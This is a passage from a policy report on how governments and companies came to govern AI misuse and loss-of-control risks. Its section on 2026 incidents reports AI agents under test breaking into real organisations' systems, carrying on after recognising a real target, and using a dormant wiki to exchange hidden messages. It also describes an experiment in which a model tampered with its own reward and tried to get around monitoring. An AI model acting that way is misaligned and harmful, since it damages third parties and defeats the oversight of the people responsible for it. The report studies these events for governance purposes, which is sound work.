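The most common weakness was that results might not carry over to real use, and none of the 19 studies did well on this. Uuk and colleagues think no responsible study could do so for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a model will escape has to give it a real chance to escape. If they are right, regulators who wait for evidence as good as that for simpler risks will wait indefinitely. Uuk and colleagues recommend investing steadily in better tests, without taking resources from risks that have stronger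 evidence.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 judged that current systems could not sustain autonomous operation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

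### The incidents of 2026 as a test of the institutions

A few months later, the companies accidentally ran the realistic experiment when AI agents under test reached real computer systems that nobody had meant them to touch. This happened several times, and at least four cases are public in some detail.

| Incident | Who found or reported it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Mid-July, with OpenAI's role disclosed on 21 July |
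| Anthropic models in the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | 30 July |
| Unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| OpenAI agents using a dormant German-language wiki to exchange messages | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |

Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

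Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events but could not trace them to OpenAI. OpenAI found the suspicious activity independently (OpenAI, 2026). By the time the two security teams were in contact, Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its servers and begun to contain the damage.

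The alert of 27 June was one early signal. About a month before it, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents going online without permission, Axios reported, citing the company's technical report. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins. The earliest dated from April. Of the three organisations affected, Anthropic had reached two by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Other developers may have similar cases in their records, which they can't disclose unless they search for them.

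Detection was worst in the wiki case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents used the site for two months in the spring and produced roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI's leadership then knew about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

No regulator detected any of the four incidents. The British institute reported one, but it happened in the institute's own test, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute, a state body with more than 100 technical staff, had the same kind of accident as the companies it tests.

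### Who had a duty to report

California's SB 53 covers evasion of a developer's control, but the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Before the law passed, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, now says Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

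The EU's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, and the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm group act legal, notes the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which ought to make companies more willing to file.

Both companies informed the Commission before they went public, an official told reporters on 31 July, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. It is less clear whether the law required them to. The act's disputed exemption for work before release matters here because OpenAI never released the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web points to that gap and to a second one, which is that the Code of Practice has no obvious deadline for reporting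 unintended model behaviour that does no damage. The wiki case caused no measurable harm.

Regulators could learn most from near misses, such as a model that escapes a test environment but does no damage, because these reveal a danger with little harm. But the reporting rules in California and the EU work best when something has already gone badly wrong, and Britain imposes no duty to report.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose it and from outsiders who caught them. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. That defence holds only if the evidence reaches the government, which the law did not require in the first major case.

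### What the companies paused and changed

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it. It also tightened controls on its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research, and paused some other model work. A committee of its board oversaw the review. The company brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, to assess how the models had behaved.

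Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It later paused some of its riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August most of this work had resumed under new rules. Tests of hacking ability now run without internet access by default, instructions state which targets are off limits, and a monitor can halt a run and alert a person. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices.

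Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to restart, and no regulator had to approve the restart. The measures were still substantial, and Anthropic in particular described them in unusual detail.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had told the models they were in a simulation and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. A month later it blamed operational security and two alignment problems: models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second account fits the facts better, since in four of the six runs an older model recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on.

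Training may be part of the cause. Axios reported that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded models when they used methods it had not intended. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks on which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its test environment, interfered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulated cybersecurity scenarios.

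This experiment has the usual weakness of being run under artificial conditions, but it reproduced behaviour that had already occurred in the real world. That gives it more weight than most of the work in the review by Uuk and colleagues. Together, the incidents strengthen the case that models will break rules to finish a task. They provide much less evidence about self-preservation, which would make a system hard to shut down.

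Governments reacted with the powers they already had. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. The European Commission sent formal requests for information. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor developers as its new enforcement powers took effect.

OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the state's framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

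Three weeks later the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the existing version of California's AI safety law. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

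OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It assessed Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control, so the missing tiers matter most for that risk. A court could still decide that OpenAI met its legal duty in some other way.

### Where each risk stands on the five steps

| Step | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
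| 1. Someone names the risk | Yes, in nearly every company framework | Yes, but in fewer frameworks and few federal documents |
| 2. Someone tests for it | Yes, though the results on biological weapons are often ambiguous | Partly, with tests that may not reflect real use |
| 3. A threshold triggers a response | Yes, at some companies | Mostly on paper |
| 4. A body is responsible | Yes, in Britain, the EU and the United States | Yes in Britain and the EU, not clearly in the United States |
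| 5. Someone can enforce a duty | Yes, in the EU and California | Yes in the EU and California, with large gaps |

Catastrophic misuse reaches the fifth step, with some solid coverage at every step below it. Companies have added safeguards against biological weapons because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI delayed Astra for a similar reason. The main weakness is that companies still set the thresholds themselves. The laws also cover only the largest models, so a small specialised biology model could fall outside them.

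Loss of control also reaches the fifth step, but the second and third steps are weak. The best look inside the companies so far depended on their goodwill, because METR let each participant withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. Several frameworks contain a threshold for loss of control, but the pauses of summer 2026 followed break-ins rather than a test result. The Commission can fine a company that fails to assess the risk, but it would have to judge the company's work without a test that experts agree on. It may also have no authority over models that escape before release.

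Coverage of the two risks differs most in Washington. A testing centre and a classified threshold for hacking ability address misuse, while a planned research programme and ten documents with detailed measures address loss of control. Some of those documents may never have become law.

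## What caused the change

A good account of how both risks became governed has to explain three facts. Misuse has deeper coverage than loss of control. Governments did almost nothing about severe risks when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, although it already wrote fluent text, but in 2023 they acted within months of ChatGPT's release. Testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons survived the political changes of 2025, while work on bias did not.

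Five explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true: new capabilities, an organised and well-funded community of experts, the self-interest of AI companies, a good fit with existing national security offices, and political leaders who wanted a role.

### Three ideas from political science

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that an issue reaches a government's agenda during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. People he called policy entrepreneurs put time and money into bringing the three together. The idea is easy to misuse because, with hindsight, an analyst can find a window behind almost any change in policy. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, but they also cite critics who complain that many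 applications never define or measure its concepts.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's stricter definition also requires the event to be rare, to harm or threaten a particular place or community, and to become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to COVID-19. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But many disasters do not change policy. School shootings in the United States, for example, draw attention but rarely lead to new policy.

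The third idea is the epistemic community, a network of experts who advise policymakers on a problem. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Haas (1992) says the members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy goals. Officials turn to them when a problem is too technical and uncertain for officials to judge alone, as with damage to the ozone layer. The experts can gain influence this way even if they are wrong, and their influence lasts if they gain positions inside the administration.

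### New capabilities

If new capabilities caused the change, governments should have acted soon after models visibly improved, and they should have dealt most thoroughly with the dangers for which they had the best evidence.

The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having prompted the change. Any minister could try ChatGPT, without applying for access as developers had to for GPT-3. Less than four months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and published results from tests on weapons and self-replication. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to the idea that AI threatened humanity.

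ChatGPT is an imperfect focusing event by Birkland's definition, because it did little immediate harm and affected no place in particular. It better fits Kingdon's looser definition, which includes powerful symbols and a policymaker's own experience.

The second prediction fits the evidence less well. Company frameworks set some of their most detailed thresholds for biological weapons, yet the largest trial of its kind found that models from mid-2025 gave novices little practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the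 internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction.

Three of the tasks formed the core of that process. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

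The trial does not prove that the models were harmless. So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The trial also used models from summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

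AI made a much bigger difference to biology problems solved at a computer than to lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison.

Companies had written their first biological thresholds well before either study. The laboratory trial shows that detailed rules came before good evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory work, though not that these if-then commitments were a mistake. Something besides demonstrated capability must therefore have drawn attention to biology. One reason was how deadly a pandemic could be, and another was probably the number of biosecurity experts available to help.

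The capabilities explanation fits less well here, because officials included self-replication in the White House commitments when the best available model did not yet pose that danger.

### An organised expert community

Companies and governments began to act on loss of control before any serious public incident had occurred. Anthropic's first policy, President Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 all addressed it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. An epistemic community can explain this where focusing events cannot, because experts can describe a danger before it happens. For example, the team that tested GPT-4 for self-replication later proposed the idea behind frontier safety frameworks.

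Members of the AI safety field had spread their ideas through careers advice, web forums, forecasts and prize competitions as well as research papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's burdens but perhaps also without some of its strengths.

They also had little to do with researchers who study present harms. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, and the model classified 95.4% of them as hardly engaging with the other field. Many of these papers probably deal with narrow technical problems, so the figure doesn't measure hostility.

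It is debatable whether the field met Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its members shared values, beliefs about causes and policy goals, but the definition also requires recognised expertise, and critics such as Timnit Gebru disputed theirs. The support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023 must have helped, since officials could hardly dismiss the expertise of two of the most respected people in machine learning.

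Stix and Maas had argued that experts need to present a united front. Their model was a group of technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The group agreed closely on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped make possible the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Researchers concerned about AI were far less united in 2023, but governments still acted. When officials need answers quickly, agreement within one well-organised group may be enough to prompt action.

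Philosophers also dispute the field's central belief about causes, that AI agents will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that agents would therefore pursue it so far as to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. An AI system might have similar scruples. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

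A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of how it will act, especially after the incidents of 2026. But Thorstad's objection remains, and governments began treating loss of control as a risk while experts were still arguing about its theoretical basis. This fits Haas's account, in which uncertainty makes expert advice more valuable.

### The money behind the experts

The community was also well funded. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The grant-maker's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in existential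 risks.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had one who had come directly from OpenAI. Politico also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to organisations, some of which were large:

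| Recipient | Grants |
|---|---|
| CSET, the Georgetown research centre | $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity in spring 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |

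Critics feared that the money would crowd out other concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that a focus on existential dangers would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress has a limited attention span for technology. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and its fellows might help write laws that affected both companies.

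Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. But Open Philanthropy had told applicants in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it added that the programme valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the funders or the people they supported. RAND and CSET said that donors do not influence their conclusions.

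Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown largely because officials in Washington had too few technical experts of their own. The fellows have often become those experts. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, everyone who has completed the fellowship has stayed in policy or public service, which is the route to lasting influence that Haas described.

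Politico documented the fellows' access to policymakers much better than their effect on policy. It did not identify any provision that a fellow had written into a bill. Its clearest example of direct persuasion is a licensing plan that the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff in April 2023, but Congress never passed a licensing law. Federal documents also cover cyberattacks and weapons far more thoroughly than AI systems that pursue their own goals, the opposite of what would be expect if Open Philanthropy, whose main concern was human survival, had bought the agenda. However, its biosecurity grants may explain some of the attention to misuse.

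The timing is another problem for this explanation, because the experts had been issuing warnings for years and federal officials had mostly ignored them. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected, and found that warnings from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present". However, the network did become stronger in 2022, when Horizon began and the Center for AI Safety received its grant, so ChatGPT was not the only change by 2023.

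### Company self-interest

Critics accuse AI companies of talking about distant dangers to distract lawmakers from rules on copyright, bias and privacy, which would have cost the companies money immediately. They also accuse the companies of wanting rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Raji made this second argument about licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate.

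The personal and financial ties make this worth taking seriously. Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy.

Levine argued that rules for frontier models would mainly burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and so help their smaller competitors. The state laws that followed support his argument, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A licensing system might have worked differently, as Raji feared, but not all the companies wanted one. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Several companies later fought the strictest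 bills, which weakens the claim that they wanted regulation to protect them.

Self-interest better explains the form the rules took. Companies choose their own thresholds in their frameworks, under the EU's Code of Practice and under SB 53. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) treat ChatGPT's release as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they extend Kingdon's term "policy entrepreneur" to companies active in every part of the policy process, from defining problems to carrying out solutions. According to NUS, Taeihagh's university in Singapore, the researchers found fewer clashes between these companies and governments than they had expected.

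In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further and describe industry interference in which governments are complicit. Lobbying has certainly increased. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that the number of people lobbying Congress on AI grew by nearly 170% over three years. That count covers every AI issue, including data centre construction, so it does not show how much of the lobbying concerned rules on severe risks.

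Companies may also have been more comfortable addressing misuse than loss of control, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot carries most of the blame for the attack, while a developer is clearly at fault if its model escapes. This would help explain why misuse is covered in more depth, but it is a guess about motives, and companies also had practical reasons to start with misuse.

### Fit with national security offices

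Governments already had people whose job was to stop cyberattacks and biological weapons. If this explains the change, risks that resemble familiar threats should have received detailed measures first, and those measures should have survived changes of government.

Both predictions hold. Misuse is covered in more depth, and its fit with existing policy concerns was visible before ChatGPT. Schiff sorted the problems in federal AI documents and placed misuse by hostile actors among the traditional concerns of technology policy, along with military security. The category nearest to loss of control, "value alignment", was in a different group with fairness and human rights. This was one researcher's classification of documents mainly from the executive branch, but it matches what happened later.

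In 2025 the Trump administration and Britain's Labour government, despite their very different politics, both kept their AI institutes' security work and dropped their work on bias. Hostility to "ideological bias" could explain the American decision, but it is much less convincing as an explanation for the British one. The two decisions were not fully independent, however, because British ministers wanted to stay close to Washington.

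Nuclear weapons are an exception. No threat has older or better-funded security offices, but company frameworks usually cover nuclear weapons in much less detail than biological ones, for the practical reasons OpenAI gave. The existence of an office therefore does not guarantee detailed coverage, which also depends on whether a model could plausibly provide what an attacker lacks.

Catastrophic misuse fit the work of existing security agencies, but that cannot explain the timing of the change, since those agencies had existed for decades. It also cannot explain why the EU and three US states covered loss of control in their rules, since no security agency had traditionally dealt with it.

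### Political leaders who wanted a role

Rishi Sunak is the best example of a leader who made a difference. His government decided to hold a summit and, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out, limited it precisely to the safety of the most advanced models. Other hosts might have chosen a broader agenda, as France and India later did.

The Institute for Government, a London think tank, suggested that Sunak may have wanted a lasting legacy and a distraction from more mundane domestic problems. It also thought he genuinely believed the subject mattered, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. These motives are compatible, and people outside Downing Street cannot easily tell how much each one mattered.

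Two years later Sunak said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", according to Olson (2025) in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, because, he said, companies were working well with the researchers who tested their models in London. Olson describes this as a considerable softening, but Sunak had also opposed early regulation in 2023, and he supported voluntary testing both times.

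Britain's policy did not depend on Sunak, since it continued after the Conservatives lost power in July 2024. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes three years in which several Conservative and Labour governments built British capacity on AI. The EU's rules came out of long negotiations that no single leader controlled. In the United States one leader could undo a great deal, as President Trump did by revoking Biden's order, but the testing centre survived.

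### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Why 2023 and not 2020? | Why does misuse have deeper coverage? | Why did security work survive 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Strong, because ChatGPT made progress visible to everyone | Weak, because evidence of practical help with biology was thin | Partial, because models kept getting better at hacking |
| Expert community | Partial, because it had proposals ready but had existed for years | Weak, because its main concern was human survival | Weak |
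| Company self-interest | Partial, because companies had new products and access to leaders | Partial, because misuse puts most of the blame on users | Partial, because companies supported a voluntary testing body |
| Fit with security offices | None, because the offices were much older | Strong | Strong |
| Political leaders | Partial, because Sunak chose to hold a summit that year | Weak | Weak, because leaders changed and the work continued |

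In the most convincing account, each cause explains a different part of the change. ChatGPT opened the policy window, and nothing else changed so sharply at the right moment. The best explanation for why loss of control became a governed risk without an incident is that experts could describe it and test for it. Security offices made the governance of misuse more thorough and lasting. Companies mostly influenced how binding the rules became, and leaders influenced where and how quickly governments acted.

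The conclusion about timing is the most certain of these. The one about companies is the least certain, because companies exert much of their influence in private meetings and the public record is mostly what they chose to say.

### What one case cannot show

All five causes were present at once, and some people were involved in several of them. Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET and then oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. He was later running RAND when it received Open Philanthropy's grants, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. A historian could cite his career as evidence that the expert community, security concerns or company influence caused the change.

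Experts warned about AI throughout the 2010s and governments did little, so warnings did not cause the change by themselves. But one case is not enough to establish what would have happened in 2023 if one of the causes had been missing. Without the warnings, officials might have discovered loss of control for themselves after using ChatGPT, or they might have worried only about cheating in schools and job losses.

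Haas and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. ChatGPT makes such a comparison unusually practical because people in most countries learned about it at almost the same time. A researcher could check whether what each government published on AI between ChatGPT's release and the Bletchley summit mentioned loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The researcher could then compare the results with each country's situation before ChatGPT, including how many AI safety researchers and funded advisers it had, whether it had a leading AI company, and which ministry was in charge of AI.

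The explanations predict different results:

- If new capabilities were the main cause, governments almost everywhere should have begun to mention loss of control.
- If experts were the main cause, it should appear mostly in countries where they were already established.
- If companies were the main cause, it should appear mostly in countries with a leading developer.
- If fit with security was the main cause, misuse should appear first and in most detail where a security ministry was in charge.
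- If leaders were the main cause, similar countries should differ according to who governed them.

The comparison would have to stop at the Bletchley summit, because 28 countries agreed to the same text there. A government that mentioned loss of control afterwards might have been repeating that text.

Sweden gives a hint of what such a study might find. Two of the best-known academics who warn about extreme risks, Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström, are Swedish, but the country had no leading AI company. Bruinsma and colleagues describe its parliament as relatively silent on AI, so prominent experts were apparently not enough to make Swedish politicians act. But Sweden could also leave regulation to the EU, so a fair comparison would need to treat the EU as one case or focus on countries outside it.

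## What the case predicts for risks still neglected

Comparing countries is one way to test what caused the change, and applying the same causes to other risks is another. If these causes explain why institutions took on loss of control and catastrophic misuse, they should also help explain which risks institutions still neglect and predict which they will take on next.

### Six questions about a risk

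The causes suggest six yes-or-no questions:

1. Can someone test for the risk on one model before release? Company thresholds depend on such tests.
2. Is one developer answerable? A company can promise to withhold its own model, but it can't promise to change a whole industry.
3. Does an existing office own the harm? Security agencies already dealt with weapons and hacking.
4. Is there a funded expert community? Experts had proposals on loss of control ready before any serious incident.
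5. Has there been a visible event? ChatGPT let every minister see how far AI had come.
6. Can governments address the risk without a fight over who gains and who loses? Almost nobody gains from an epidemic, but many people gain from automation that costs others their jobs.

The questions leave out political leaders' interest in a risk, because that depends on who the leader is. They also leave out severity, because experts called loss of control potentially catastrophic for years while governments did almost nothing.

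OpenAI has its own list of criteria for the risks it tracks, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Only measurability appears on both lists. OpenAI's last criterion tends to exclude harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual shift of income or power, unless they can't be reversed. It limits the framework's scope but doesn't show that slow harms are small.

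The trade publication TechTarget notes that bias, effects on jobs and concentration of power rarely have a clear owner or a single point of failure.

The six questions come from the cases of loss of control and catastrophic misuse, so their fit with those two risks proves little. A fairer check would apply them to a third risk.

### Harmful manipulation as a check

Harmful manipulation has been governed inconsistently. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy, but removed the category in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

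OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The blogger thezvi quotes that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and calls it "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level concerns models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The company tests for this ability with human participants, but in March 2026 it still called the threshold "exploratory" (Google DeepMind, 2026). The April 2026 version of the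 framework keeps manipulation as one of three misuse risks, but the lower warning levels it introduces don't cover manipulation.

OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, which covers harmful manipulation, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 includes tiers for that risk. The law thus brought persuasion back into OpenAI's published policies thirteen months after the company had removed it.

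#### What the British experiments found

In December 2025 the journal *Science* published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion so far, led by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then talked with one of 19 AI models for nine minutes on average, while the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

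The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what makes AI persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A model with ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different final training | 3.5 |
| Open models that pick the most promising of at least 12 replies each time | 2.3 |
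| Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information made little difference, although fear of targeted messages has dominated public debate since the claims about Cambridge Analytica and the votes of 2016. The number of factual claims mattered much more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

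Persuasive models were also less accurate. When told to focus on information, one version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to make the models persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect. AISI's *How do AI models persuade* suggests that accuracy may fall because models run out of reliable facts.

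These experiments show that testers can measure how persuasive an individual model is. But a test before release can miss persuasiveness that is added later. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a second model that predicted which reply would persuade best. Anyone with modest resources could do the same with a model after its release.

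The effect outside a paid survey is uncertain. AISI has seen little evidence that anyone uses conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, and doubts whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled arguments.

#### How manipulation scores

AI models can clearly be tested for harmful manipulation. The risk also has funded experts at AISI, which has published research on human influence since 2024. The developer shares responsibility with whoever runs the manipulation campaign. Election and consumer authorities oversee parts of the harm, but no office oversees all of it. No visible disaster has involved a persuasive chatbot. Any rule has to separate manipulation from legitimate political argument, and politicians will fight about where to draw that line.

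These mixed answers match the uneven coverage of the risk. One company dropped the risk, another gave it a provisional threshold, and EU law made signatories of the Code assess it. The match would be more convincing if someone had written down the answers in 2024.

### The four risks with the least coverage

Among the 24 risks that Hung and colleagues looked for in 684 US federal documents, these four have the fewest mentions.

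| Risk | Meaning | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | Mistreatment of AI systems that may be able to feel | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | Harm from the way AI agents interact | 9 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | AI makes people's skills and creative work worth less | 16 | 0 |
| Concentration of power | AI gives a few people or organisations much more wealth and control | 21 | 1 |

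The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the same four risks, plus environmental harm, have the least coverage in the wider collection of about 1,000 documents. The 684 documents come from that collection, so this is not independent confirmation.

### What 272 experts consider severe

Neglect would matter less if experts thought these risks were minor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers.

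For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or global democratic collapse. The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity alongside the counts of federal documents.

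| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it | With specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Competitive pressure | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

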